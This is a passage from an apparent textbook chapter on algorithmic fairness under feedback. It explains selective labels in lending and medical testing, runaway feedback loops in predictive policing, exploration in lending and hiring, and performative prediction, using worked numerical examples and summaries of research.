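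A cutoff score of 60 for both groups would accept 75% of the applicants in each group who would repay. But in the lender's records, it would accept 75% of A's repayers and 92% of B's, because the officers had already rejected most of B's lower-scoring applicants. The cutoff therefore appears to favour B. To equalise the measured rates at 75%, the lender raises B's cutoff to 72, which lowers the true positive rate among all of B's applicants to 45%.

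Kallus and Zhou call the unfairness that remains after such an adjustment "residual unfairness". They measure it by calculating how far each group's true positive rate falls between the accepted applicants and the whole population, then subtracting one group's fall from the other's. Here the rate falls by 30 points in B and not at all in A, so the residual unfairness is 30 points. They attribute it to a "disparate benefit of the doubt", meaning that the officers had been willing to lend to A's lower scorers but mostly not to B's. They prove that if past screening left the recorded repayers with higher scores than all repayers in one group, and lower scores in the other, then every rule that equalises true positive rates on the records harms the group that faced the harsher screening. The only exceptions are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone.

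That condition is hard to meet, because a sensible lender rejects low scorers from both groups. Kallus and Zhou therefore also prove a version in which screening raises scores in both groups, but more in one. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, this difference was enough to disadvantage the worse-off group at any measured true positive rate between 58% and 95%.

If outcomes are missing at random, reweighting solves the problem. The lender counts each recorded repayer from group B who scored below 70 five times, because officers accepted one in five such applicants, and recovers a bar of 60 for both groups. The lender needs the files of rejected applicants, which lenders usually keep, to work out how likely each kind of applicant was to get a loan.

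Police forces have no such files on the people they didn't stop. Kallus and Zhou trained a model to predict who was carrying a weapon, using records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, in which officers stopped and searched pedestrians. They adjusted the model so that it would target 11% of innocent people in every racial group, then used census data to estimate how it would perform across the city.

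| Group | Innocent people wrongly targeted, in the stop records | Estimate for the city |
|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% |
| Black | 11% | 14% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% |
| Other | 11% | 16% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% |

The estimates assume that, within each precinct and racial group, the people police stopped resemble everyone else, even in the recorded reasons for suspicion. This is hard to believe, since officers stopped them for those reasons. The table is therefore weak evidence for the individual percentages, but better evidence that correcting only for where and whom the police stopped is enough to undo the adjustment.

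### Unequal medical testing

Garg, Balachandar and Pierson give medical testing and lending as examples of the same problem. A doctor decides whom to test, and a model learns to predict who will test positive. Doctors also act on information that may not be recorded, such as how much pain a patient seems to be in, so untested patients can differ from tested patients with identical records.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease, and doctors test A twice as often.

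| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 300 | 150 |
| Cases found | 80 | 50 |
| Cases found, as a share of all patients | 8% | 5% |
| Cases found, as a share of tested patients | 27% | 33% |
| Cases missed | 20 | 50 |

The disease is equally common in both groups. But a model that treats untested patients as healthy will learn that it is less common in group B, while one trained only on tested patients will learn that it is more common there.

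Equal accuracy on the tested patients can also hide a difference between the groups as a whole. Suppose a model flags 80% of the diagnosed patients in each group but only 20% of the undiagnosed ones, who have fewer recorded symptoms. It detects 68% of all cases in A and 50% in B. An audit of the test results would show equal true positive rates, even though the model misses more of the cases in B, the group doctors already tested too rarely.

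Because the disease exists whether or not anyone tests for it, a hospital can check by testing a random sample of the patients its doctors chose not to test. But the sample has to be large. With 200 of these patients from each group, the hospital would expect to find about 6 cases in A and 12 in B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

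## Retraining on data that past decisions produced

Institutions usually refit their models over time. A lender, for example, refits its rule as repayment records arrive, but those records come only from applicants the old rule accepted. A bias in the data can then sustain itself even if applicants and their chances of repaying never change. Researchers have studied the problem most closely in policing, where recorded crime depends partly on where officers go.

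### An urn model of patrols

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled software that assigns patrols using past crime records. They used an urn, a standard device in probability: someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. In the policing version, one officer covers two districts, North and South, and the file of recorded crimes starts with six from North and four from South. Each day:

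1. The officer goes to one district, with a probability equal to that district's share of the file.
2. The officer finds a crime there with probability λ.
3. If the officer finds one, the file gains a record from that district. The other district adds nothing.

Suppose λ is the same in both districts, so the right split of patrols is 50–50. The next record comes from North with probability 0.6, which would give North 7 of 11 records. Otherwise North has 6 of 11. Its expected share is

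0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

The same calculation applies at every later step, so on average the 6-to-4 start never corrects itself. Individual cities vary because a few early finds can move North's share of patrols a long way before it settles. The long-run share is a random draw from a beta distribution with parameters 6 and 4, and in about three quarters of cases North permanently ends up with more than half the patrols. If the file had started with 600 and 400 records, the long-run share would almost always lie between 57% and 63%, so a larger biased file makes the error more durable. An officer who instead chose a district each day by tossing a fair coin would eventually learn that the two were alike.

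If the districts differ, patrols don't settle at the right split either. With x as North's share of the file, North's expected share of new records is

xλ_N / (xλ_N + (1 − x)λ_S)

Suppose a police department divides its patrols between two districts, North and South, in proportion to the crime recorded in each, and only records crime that patrols find. If South has more crime, North's share of newly recorded crime is smaller than its share of patrols, so its share of patrols keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol finds crime 10% of the time in one district and 11% in the other, the officer eventually goes only to the second.

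This drift can be very slow. If the police keep every record, starting with 600 from North and 400 from South, and South has the higher rate, the file must grow to about 69,000 records before South gets even half the patrols. The drift is much faster when a system discards old data. Suppose the police retrain once a year, using only the previous year's records. Ignoring chance, the ratio of South's records to North's then grows by a factor of λ_S/λ_N each year.

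| North's share of patrols | Equal crime | 10% more crime in South | 50% more crime in South |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| After 5 years | 60% | 48% | 16% |
| After 10 years | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| After 20 years | 60% | 18% | Under 0.1% |
| Share that matches crime | 50% | 48% | 40% |

In the middle column, the police would reach the right split after five years and then move away from it. Ensign and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated two districts of Oakland, California, with old records gradually disappearing. The district with 57% of the pair's crime received practically all the patrols within 1,000 simulated days.

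### Correcting for where officers went

The loop arises because a district's new records depend on both its crime and its patrols. Ensign and colleagues remove the second influence by discarding some of the records. When the officer finds a crime in North, the system keeps the record with probability 1 − x, the chance that the officer would have been in South. It keeps a record from South with probability x. The chances of adding a record are then

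- North: x × λ_N × (1 − x)
- South: (1 − x) × λ_S × x

The factor x(1 − x) appears in both, so new records arrive in the ratio λ_N to λ_S regardless of where patrols have been going. Suppose the officer spends 900 days in North and 100 in South, and finds a crime on a tenth of the days in each. The file would gain 90 records from North and 10 from South without the correction, but about nine from each with it.

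This wastes 82 of the 100 records. A department could instead keep them all and divide each district's count by its share of patrols, which gives 90/0.9 = 100 and 10/0.1 = 100. Survey statisticians use the same method when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. This reweighting also corrects a lender's records when outcomes are missing at random.

Both versions require every district to have some chance of a patrol. Ensign and colleagues corrected PredPol, a widely used commercial program, in a simulation that chose each day's district by lottery, with better odds for the district with more predicted crime. In practice, PredPol marks a fixed number of the highest-risk boxes on a map. If officers spend all their patrol time in those boxes, no weight can recover what they would have found elsewhere. The department would have to send some patrols to other places at random.

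### Why residents' reports do not remove the loop

Residents also report crimes, and they do so in both districts wherever the officer happens to be. Suppose the system gives these reports a weight of w and the officer's own discoveries a weight of 1 − w, and that both reflect true crime rates. North's share then settles at the value of x that satisfies

x = λ_N[(1 − w)x + w] / (λ_N[(1 − w)x + w] + λ_S[(1 − w)(1 − x) + w])

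If North and South have equal crime, the solution is one half, so reports eventually remove the imbalance of a 6-to-4 start. If South has twice as much crime as North, reports reduce the error but don't eliminate it.

| Weight on residents' reports | North's share of patrols |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 8.9% |
| 50% | 26.8% |
| 90% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 33.3%, the correct share |

Residents' reports ensure that North has some records, but South still gains extra ones from its extra patrols. The remaining error can be small. With equal weights, 60% of patrols would go to the busier of the two Oakland districts instead of 57%. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it remained prone to runaway feedback even with many reports in the data. They propose correcting only the officer's discoveries and giving residents' reports full weight in the district the officer didn't visit.

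The table assumes that residents everywhere report the same share of crimes. Suppose each district has 100 burglaries, but victims report 60% of them in North and 30% in South. A system that uses only reports would send two thirds of its patrols to North. This error involves no feedback, and correcting for patrol frequency wouldn't help, because patrols didn't cause it.

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, studied this problem using a survey in which about 10,000 people in Bogotá, Colombia, said whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. The researchers simulated crimes to match each district's rates, removed the unreported ones and fitted a model similar to PredPol's. Predicted hot spots moved from districts with high crime and little reporting to districts where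 people reported more, including some with only moderate crime.

The direction of this bias is hard to guess. In one American study that Akpinar and colleagues cite, victims reported 44% of assaults in which both people were Black, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. A police force could correct for reporting rates if it knew them by district, but surveys that detailed are rare.

### The Oakland simulation and its critics

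Much of the public debate started with Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, who applied PredPol's published algorithm to drug crimes in Oakland. The algorithm borrows from the study of earthquakes, where one tremor makes others nearby more likely. Its predicted crime rate for a small area at time t is

μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

where μ is the area's background rate and tᵢ is the time of each earlier recorded crime. A new record raises the prediction at once, and the effect fades at a speed set by ω. The model expects each crime to trigger θ more. If a patrol produces a record, that record makes another patrol in the same place more likely.

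Lum and Isaac estimated actual drug use in Oakland by combining a national health survey with a synthetic population of the city. They estimated that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but police had made about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

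That result reflects bias in the original records, not feedback, because the simulated patrols didn't change what police recorded. In a separate run, Lum and Isaac added 20% to the recorded crimes wherever the algorithm sent officers. Its predictions for those places then rose further and further above those for the rest of the city. The 20% was an assumption, so the run shows what would happen if patrols uncovered more crime, but not whether they do.

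PredPol replied that it doesn't use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the Oakland data also included crimes that led to no arrest, and that any police records will reflect uneven police attention or uneven reporting. She added that the feedback result holds even if the estimates of drug use are wrong. These points defend the feedback mechanism well, but they don't establish how strong it is for burglary or car theft, which the police mostly learn about from victims.

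Patrols may also deter crime. If they prevent more recorded crimes than they uncover, a targeted district's records fall and the next model sends officers elsewhere. The loop then corrects itself, although the falling records are poor evidence of how much crime there would be without patrols.

### Evidence from working systems

The Los Angeles police tested an early version of the algorithm in three divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 boxes, each 500 feet square, to patrol in their spare time. The boxes came from either the algorithm or a human analyst, chosen at random each day, and the officers didn't know which. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on algorithm days with arrests on analyst days and found no significant difference in their racial make-up, either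 across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40).

Officers made about twice as many arrests in the boxes the algorithm chose as in those the analysts chose, but the algorithm's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were similar in two divisions. In the third, they were lower in the algorithm's boxes, at 8.5% compared with 14.9% in the analysts'.

The trial is good evidence that replacing the analysts with the algorithm didn't immediately change who was arrested. As Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge, it can't show whether arrests were biased under both. It also didn't count stops or searches that ended without an arrest. The trial is poorly suited to detecting feedback because the two methods alternated from day to day within the same division. Records produced under each method could influence later choices under the other, and any slow drift would have affected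 both. The system predicted only burglary, car theft and theft from cars, for which feedback should be relatively weak. Akpinar and colleagues also note that the researchers were affiliated with PredPol.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) came closer to measuring the feedback loop itself. In November 2019, a large American jurisdiction added two kinds of burglary to the crimes PredPol used, which changed the boxes on the map that officers were told to patrol. The software kept computing boxes from the old list of crimes without sending them out, so Jabri could compare places of similar risk with and without the instruction to patrol. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about three incidents per 1,000 boxes. The evidence that they increased recorded traffic incidents was weaker.

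These effects have opposite signs, so the direction of the loop depends on which crimes are in the training data. A model trained on serious crimes would tend to move patrols away from places they had just visited, while one trained on traffic incidents would tend to send them back. Jabri also found that patrols widened racial gaps in arrests. The gap for serious violent crime grew because arrests of white people fell, while the gap for traffic incidents seemed to grow because officers arrested more Black people. The Los Angeles trial could have missed such an effect, since officers were sent to boxes in both conditions.

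Whether hot-spot patrols drive a feedback loop also depends on how officers behave. In the Pittsburgh experiment reported in *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), patrols took a community-oriented approach, and the researchers found no sign that they led to excessive arrests of minorities. According to Akpinar and colleagues, about 20,000 patrols produced four arrests, while serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones. With so few arrests, such patrols add almost nothing to the arrest data that could drive a loop.

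Evidence from deployed systems is more troubling. The Markup, a news organisation, noted that the Oakland study had not used predictions delivered to a police force. With Gizmodo, it obtained more than 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had delivered to dozens of American agencies. The Markup's *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021) reports persistent differences in race and income between the neighbourhoods the software targeted and those it didn't. Feedback could produce this pattern, but so could differences in crime or in how often people report it.

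### What simulations can establish

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) compared PredPol with simpler hot-spot methods, which map where past crimes were densest. The study replayed recorded crimes in Baltimore over 300 days under eight combinations of police numbers, crime types and reporting. After each simulated day, the algorithms received data only on crimes that officers had detected or residents had reported.

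PredPol detected the most crime on average in seven of the eight settings, and in five it had the smallest gap between Black and white neighbourhoods in their average share of police. But its patrols became less evenly spread across neighbourhoods over time in all eight. Patrols also became less even in six settings under a hot-spot method that used one month of data, and in three under one that used a longer history. By the last day, the longer-history method was the most accurate in six settings. A short trial could therefore favour an algorithm that does worse later.

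The direction of the racial bias also depended on which crime data PredPol used. Its patrols drifted towards Black neighbourhoods when it used only aggravated assaults, as the Oakland results might suggest, but mostly towards white neighbourhoods when it used all crimes.

Unlike a field trial, a simulation like this can run several algorithms on the same crimes, hold crime fixed while patrols change, and reveal which assumptions reverse a result. But it can't show whether those assumptions are true. Semsar and colleagues treated recorded crimes as all the crimes that had occurred, gave each officer in a neighbourhood a 50% chance of detecting a crime there, applied one reporting rate to the whole city and left out deterrence. Jabri's results suggest that leaving out deterrence matters. The Baltimore findings are therefore a reason to monitor particular neighbourhoods, but they don't show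 that a deployed system has over-policed them.

The right comparison for predictive policing is also disputed. At a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Place-Based Predictive Policing* (2025), the criminologist Jerry Ratcliffe argued for judging prediction against what police already do, since sergeants have always sent officers where they expected trouble. That standard is fair for choosing between an algorithm and a sergeant, but a sergeant who relies on the same records can create the same feedback loop, so an algorithm that matches current practice may still create one. This still matters in practice because predictive tools are now common in everyday police systems, although many early programmes have ended or changed.

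### A lender that stops too soon

In lending, the loop can cut off data on a group entirely, because a lender observes repayment only on the loans it makes. Suppose a lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even, and 90% of applicants in both groups would repay. It makes 100 trial loans in group A and 10 in group B, and stops lending to any group whose observed repayment rate is below 80%. It would drop group A only after at least 21 defaults, which happens less than 0.1% of the time. Three or more defaults would be enough for it to drop group B, and that happens about 7% of the time.

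If the lender wrongly stops lending to B, it receives no more repayment records from B, and every later model repeats the mistake. A lender that is too optimistic about B, however, keeps lending, sees the defaults and corrects its estimate. Retraining therefore removes errors in a group's favour more reliably than errors against it. The smaller group is more at risk of the errors that persist because the lender has less early data on it.

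The lender can learn how often B's applicants repay through exploration, which means accepting some of them at random. Suppose it accepts a random 5% of B's next 1,000 applicants, and about 45 of these 50 borrowers repay. The estimated repayment rate is then 90%, give or take eight points, which is usually enough to show that lending to B is profitable. Because each applicant had a 1-in-20 chance of a loan, the lender can count each result 20 times to estimate how any other rule would have performed across the whole group, including its true positive rate. Without exploration, the unseen labels would leave only wide bounds on that performance.

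In 2020, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues showed in *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* that a lender may never reach the best rule if it keeps refitting a fixed cutoff to the applicants it accepted. If every applicant has some chance of acceptance, the lender can learn the best rule, with or without a fairness constraint. This guarantee covers only the long run, so early decisions may still be unfair, and learning may be slow when the chance of acceptance is tiny.

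A lender can also explore without a lottery, by giving applicants the benefit of the doubt when it has little evidence. In one common method, the upper confidence bound, the lender judges a group by its observed repayment rate plus an allowance for uncertainty. If 7 of 10 borrowers in B have repaid, adding two standard errors to the observed 70% gives 99%, so the lender keeps lending to B. If 70 of 100 have repaid, the result is 79%, and it stops. Because the allowance is large when evidence is scarce and shrinks as it accumulates, a few unlucky early defaults no longer exclude a group for good.

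Danielle Li, Lindsey Raymond and Peter Bergman applied this idea to recruitment in *Hiring as Exploration*, first released in 2020. They used applications to a large American company to compare a conventional résumé-screening model with one that favoured applicants whose prospects were more uncertain. Both models selected applicants who were more likely to be hired after an interview than those the company's recruiters had chosen. But the conventional model selected far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants than the recruiters had, while the second increased diversity. Because the study used past applications, it had to estimate how people the company never interviewed would have done.

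### Who pays for exploration

If the lender was too pessimistic about B, the lender and the borrowers both gain from the 50 exploratory loans. If only 60% of B would repay, the lender loses money and about 20 borrowers default. Later applicants benefit most, because they receive better decisions, but the people in the experiment bear the risk, and some of them would have been better off if the lender had refused them.

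A lender can limit the harm from exploring by accepting every applicant who looks profitable and using chance only for the rest. Rejecting a good applicant at random reveals nothing about repayment. Kilbertus and colleagues considered rules of this kind. The lender can also offer smaller loans or forgive defaults on exploratory loans, although a small loan gives less evidence about whether someone would repay a large one.

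In other settings, the burden of exploration falls on different people. An employer with a fixed number of interviews must turn someone else away for each applicant it interviews for exploration. A court that releases a defendant it would normally detain benefits the defendant but puts other people at risk. Random patrols impose police attention on residents whom officers have no reason to watch based on existing data, so the harm depends on what officers do when they arrive.

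Refusing to explore also harms people who would have repaid a loan but never get one. An institution that counts only the defaults it observes will therefore explore too little. As in the South African experiment, the safest place to explore is just below the current threshold.

### Models that produce their own training data

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, so developers sometimes let a model label new cases and then train its successor on those labels. Suppose 60% of applicants with one score would repay, and 40% of those with a slightly lower score would. A model that predicts the more likely outcome labels everyone with the higher score a repayer and everyone with the lower score a defaulter. A successor trained only on these labels would learn repayment rates of 100% and 0%. If members of B are more likely than other applicants to have the lower score, the labels turn a modest difference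 in repayment between the groups into a much larger one.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) tested chains of image classifiers in which each model learned from its predecessor's labels. On two sets of digit images, where colour represented group membership, accuracy fell by 10% to 15% over 40 generations and the models became less fair. On a set of faces, accuracy started at 57% and fell to chance within ten generations.

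In other tests, generative models also produced the images themselves. With celebrity photographs, the minority group eventually disappeared from the generated data. The group or class that came to dominate differed between datasets and was hard to predict.

An audit can miss these effects if its labels come from an earlier model. When Wyllie and colleagues judged each classifier by its predecessor's labels, it appeared almost 100% accurate, with practically no violation of equalized odds. Each classifier's predictions stayed close to its predecessor's, but over successive models they drifted away from the true labels. An auditor therefore needs some labels that no model in the chain produced.

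Mixing in equal amounts of real data slowed the decline considerably. So did choosing training examples to balance groups and classes, except where the generator had produced too few usable images of some groups. Later work on generative models has found that collapse isn't inevitable. In 2025, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues reported that quality deteriorates when developers replace the original data with synthetic data, but stays much more stable when they add synthetic data to the original. This doesn't settle the question of fairness, because overall quality can still hide losses for a small group.

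Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, added applicants who respond to the rule by improving their qualifications. When the model accepts an applicant who has improved, it labels that applicant as qualified, sometimes wrongly. The next training set contains a larger share of positive labels, so the next model accepts more people. Xie and Zhang prove that the acceptance rate rises every round, while the share of applicants who are actually qualified can fall after an initial gain. If human labels are scarce enough, the model ends up accepting everyone. In their experiments, some of which used credit data, acceptance approached 100% with one human label for every 20 from the model.

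Demographic parity would then hold, but only because the rule had stopped distinguishing between applicants. Xie and Zhang propose drawing each label at random according to the model's estimated probability, so that about 60 of 100 applicants with a 60% chance of repaying are labelled as repayers. This stabilises the process, but if human labellers underrated B at the start, it also preserves the resulting gap between the groups. Better use of a model's own predictions can stop a bias from growing, but detecting errors in the original labels requires outside information.

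### The European rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act addresses these loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after their release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. This duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments agreed that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

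The wording is open to interpretation. A lender that replaces its model by hand every year might argue that the system doesn't "continue to learn", even though the lender's own decisions still produce the training data. The Act's list of high-risk police uses concerns assessments of individuals, so it doesn't clearly include software that only ranks places for patrol.

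## Performative prediction, where the data depend on the deployed model

A lender that expects a borrower to default usually charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. The forecast helps cause the outcome even if the borrower never tries to influence it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction*. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) trace the name to the philosophy of language in their survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction*. Saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise instead of describing one.

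Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution of standard learning theory with a distribution map D, where D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. A fixed population is the special case in which D(θ) is the same for every θ.

### A forecast that changes repayment

Suppose a lender makes a single forecast θ for everyone in group A, the probability that they will repay, and sets their interest rate accordingly. Better forecasts bring cheaper loans, so the share of A that repays is

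0.4 + 0.5θ

The share of borrowers who repay would be 40% if the lender priced the loans as if nobody would repay, and 90% if it priced them as if everyone would. In group B the share is 0.3 + 0.5θ, which is 10 percentage points lower at any given interest rate.

The lender's first records come from a period when everyone paid the highest rate. After that, it refits its forecasts each year to the previous year's repayments.

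| | Forecast for A | A who repay | Forecast for B | B who repay | Gap in repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First records | None (highest rate) | 40% | None (highest rate) | 30% | 10 points |
| Year 1 | 40% | 60% | 30% | 45% | 15 points |
| Year 2 | 60% | 70% | 45% | 52.5% | 17.5 points |
| Year 3 | 70% | 75% | 52.5% | 56.3% | 18.8 points |
| Long run | 80% | 80% | 60% | 60% | 20 points |

The gap doubles, yet an auditor who compared the final forecasts with repayments would find the forecasts exactly right in both groups. Ten points of the final gap would exist even if both groups paid the same rate, and the other ten exist because B pays a higher one.

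### Stable and optimal models

To evaluate a model in this setting, Perdomo and colleagues define its performative risk as its average loss on the data it produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ)

Here z is one case, with its features and outcome, and the loss ℓ measures how bad the model's prediction is for that case. The parameters θ appear twice because they determine both the predictions and the population.

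A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, with each model evaluated on the population that its own deployment produces. A performatively stable model is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces, with all models evaluated on those same data. Refitting a stable model to those data therefore returns the same model.

In the loan example, retraining leads to the stable forecasts of 80% and 60%. To find the optimal ones, suppose the loss is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting repayment as 1 and default as 0. If a share p repays, the average loss is

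p(1 − p) + (p − θ)²

The first term is uncertainty that no forecast could remove, and the second is the forecast's own error.

| | A, stable | A, optimal | B, stable | B, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 80% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Share who repay | 80% | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Uncertainty | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Error of the forecast | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 |
| Total loss | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

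The optimal forecast for A is 100%, although only 90% of A then repay. Cheap loans make repayment more predictable, which outweighs the error in the forecast. The same forecast is optimal for B. The gap in repayment returns to 10 points, but the forecast now overstates B's repayment by 20 points and A's by only 10.

The optimal forecast benefits borrowers here only because of the numbers chosen. If the share of B that repays were 0.2 + 0.5θ, the stable forecast would be 40%, with a loss of 0.24. The optimal forecast would be zero, which would lower repayment to 20% and the loss to 0.20, because repayment is easier to predict when 80% of people default than when 60% do. A lender that counted its profits would notice the problem, but one that judged its model only by squared error would not.

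### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

εβ/γ < 1

The three symbols have the following meanings:

- ε is the sensitivity of the population, or how far the data move when the parameters change by one unit. The distance is again the Wasserstein distance.
- β is the smoothness of the loss, or how much its slope can change when a case or the parameters change by one unit.
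- γ is the strong convexity of the loss, or how sharply it curves upward on either side of its minimum. When γ is large, a change in the data moves the best-fitting model only slightly.

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. In the loan example, ε is 0.5 and both β and γ are 2, so the distance halves each time. The forecasts for A of 40%, 60% and 70% are 40, 20 and 10 percentage points below the stable forecast of 80%.

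If the condition fails, repeated retraining may never converge. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes hospitals that use predictions of readmission to decide who gets follow-up care, which can prevent the readmission. Suppose a hospital offers this care to a type of patient whenever their predicted risk is at least 30%, and the care cuts their risk from 40% to 20%. If the model predicts 40%, the patients get care and 20% are readmitted. The hospital then refits its model, the prediction drops to 20%, the care stops and 40% are readmitted. With further refits, the prediction keeps alternating between 40% and 20%. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which the prediction alternates between 0 and 1.

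The 30% cutoff causes this. A tiny change in the forecast can double or halve readmissions, so no finite ε bounds the population's response. No forecast is stable, but a forecast of 30% is optimal. It is wrong by 10 points, but it keeps the care going.

When the conditions do hold, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. In the loan example this bound is 0.5, and the actual distances are 0.2 for A and 0.4 for B. The bound shrinks as the population responds less. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when the response is strong, and they look for conditions under which an institution can minimise performative risk directly.

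### What the framework covers and what it omits

Strategic classification is a special case of performative prediction. To sample from D(θ), one draws a person from the original population, lets them change their features in response to the rule, and leaves their label unchanged. The institution's best rule in the strategic classification game is the performatively optimal model.

Kehrenberg and colleagues also count the delayed impact of loans on credit scores as a special case, but the fit is looser because the basic framework assumes that the data distribution depends only on the current model. A borrower who defaulted under last year's rule still has a lower score this year. Later versions therefore let the new distribution depend on the previous one as well as on the model. The condition for convergence then becomes stricter, requiring ε(1 + β/γ) < 1. With the numbers in the loan example,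 the left side equals 1, so the guarantee would no longer apply.

The framework also leaves out shifts with outside causes, because it assumes that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same data. Retraining can amplify such a shift. If a recession lowered A's repayment by 10 points at every interest rate, the lender would raise rates in response, and A's long-run repayment would fall by 20 points, from 80% to 60%. The framework ignores selective labels too, since its lender learns everyone's outcome.

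### Criteria that hold in training and fail in use

Institutions introduce predictions to change decisions, and different decisions lead to different outcomes. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) analyse how this affects the usual fairness criteria when the applicants stay the same. The mix of features stays the same, but the relationship between features and outcomes changes, which is called concept shift. Demographic parity therefore still holds, but criteria that depend on outcomes can fail once the model is in use.

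Their simulation models whether loan applicants become homeowners. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants and 80% of high-income applicants do. A loan multiplies an applicant's odds of owning a home by ten. At first, 30% of low-income applicants get a loan. A model that considers only income predicts that low-income applicants will not become homeowners, which is correct for 55% of them in both the poorer group and the richer one. Loan officers then use the predictions to find people in the poorer group who need help. If they approve 90% of that group's low-income applicants, the prediction is correct for only 24% of them, but still for 55% in the richer group. The model now violates a fairness criterion because the officers helped more people buy homes.

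Mishler and Dalmasso recommend counterfactual criteria, which define the outcome under a specified decision. For example, a lender might ask whether an applicant would repay at 5% interest, and require equal true positive rates among those who would. New lending practices don't change who would repay at 5%, so a model that meets such a criterion in training also meets it in use, as long as the population and the effects of each decision stay the same. In the loan example, the forecasts at the highest interest rate are 40% for A and 30% for B, and at the lowest they are 90% and 80%. The model that produces these forecasts doesn't need retraining when the lender changes the rates it charges.

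The lender still has to estimate them, which requires data on similar people who received each decision. Counterfactual criteria also don't test whether a policy increases inequality, as Zezulka and Genin (2024) point out in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions to the Fair Distribution of Social Goods*. The lender could know exactly how each group would repay at every interest rate and still charge B more, widening the gap from 10 points to 20.

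### Retraining that pushes groups apart

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that a stable model can exclude a group altogether. In one example, retraining drives the smaller group away, as it did with the speech recogniser described earlier. The final model is stable and makes no errors because the people it worked badly for have left.

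In another example, group A makes up 70% of the population, and its members can game their scores much more than members of B can. Retraining for maximum accuracy settles on the strict cutoff that suits A, like the cutoff of 80 in the earlier lending example. This cutoff classifies everyone in A correctly but only 88% of B, and it wrongly rejects about a quarter of B's qualified members.

Applying a standard fairness method at each round can prevent the process from converging. Worst-case optimisation, for example, gives extra weight to the group with the larger loss. In a third example, each group's share of the population grows as the model moves in its favour. A correction towards A increases A's share, which leaves B with the larger loss under the new weights, so the next correction favours B. The model alternates between 0.2 and −0.2 indefinitely.

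Jin and colleagues propose adding a different penalty to the loss, ρ times the average of the squared group losses. Squaring makes a large loss in one group count for more, and the combined objective keeps the curvature that convergence requires. However, the penalty makes the model more responsive to changes in the data, so a stronger penalty guarantees convergence for fewer populations. If β equals γ and no individual loss exceeds 1, retraining without the penalty is guaranteed to converge when ε is below 0.5. With ρ = 1, the guarantee requires ε to be below 0.25.

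Jin and colleagues prove that, for two groups whose shares depend on how well the model serves them, raising ρ never widens the gap between their losses at the resulting stable model. The proof assumes that the larger group always has the smaller loss. Their penalties also reduced unfairness in tests on credit records, but the borrowers' responses were simulated.

### Retraining only on accepted applicants

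Missing outcomes can mislead retraining even if nobody responds to the model. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with an example, restated here for lending. Every applicant would repay a loan, but 10% have long credit files and 90% have short ones. The model has one adjustable weight, between 0 and 3. At 0, it gives everyone a 50% chance of repaying. A higher weight raises the forecast for long files and lowers it for short files by the same amount. The lender accepts anyone with a forecast of at least 50%.

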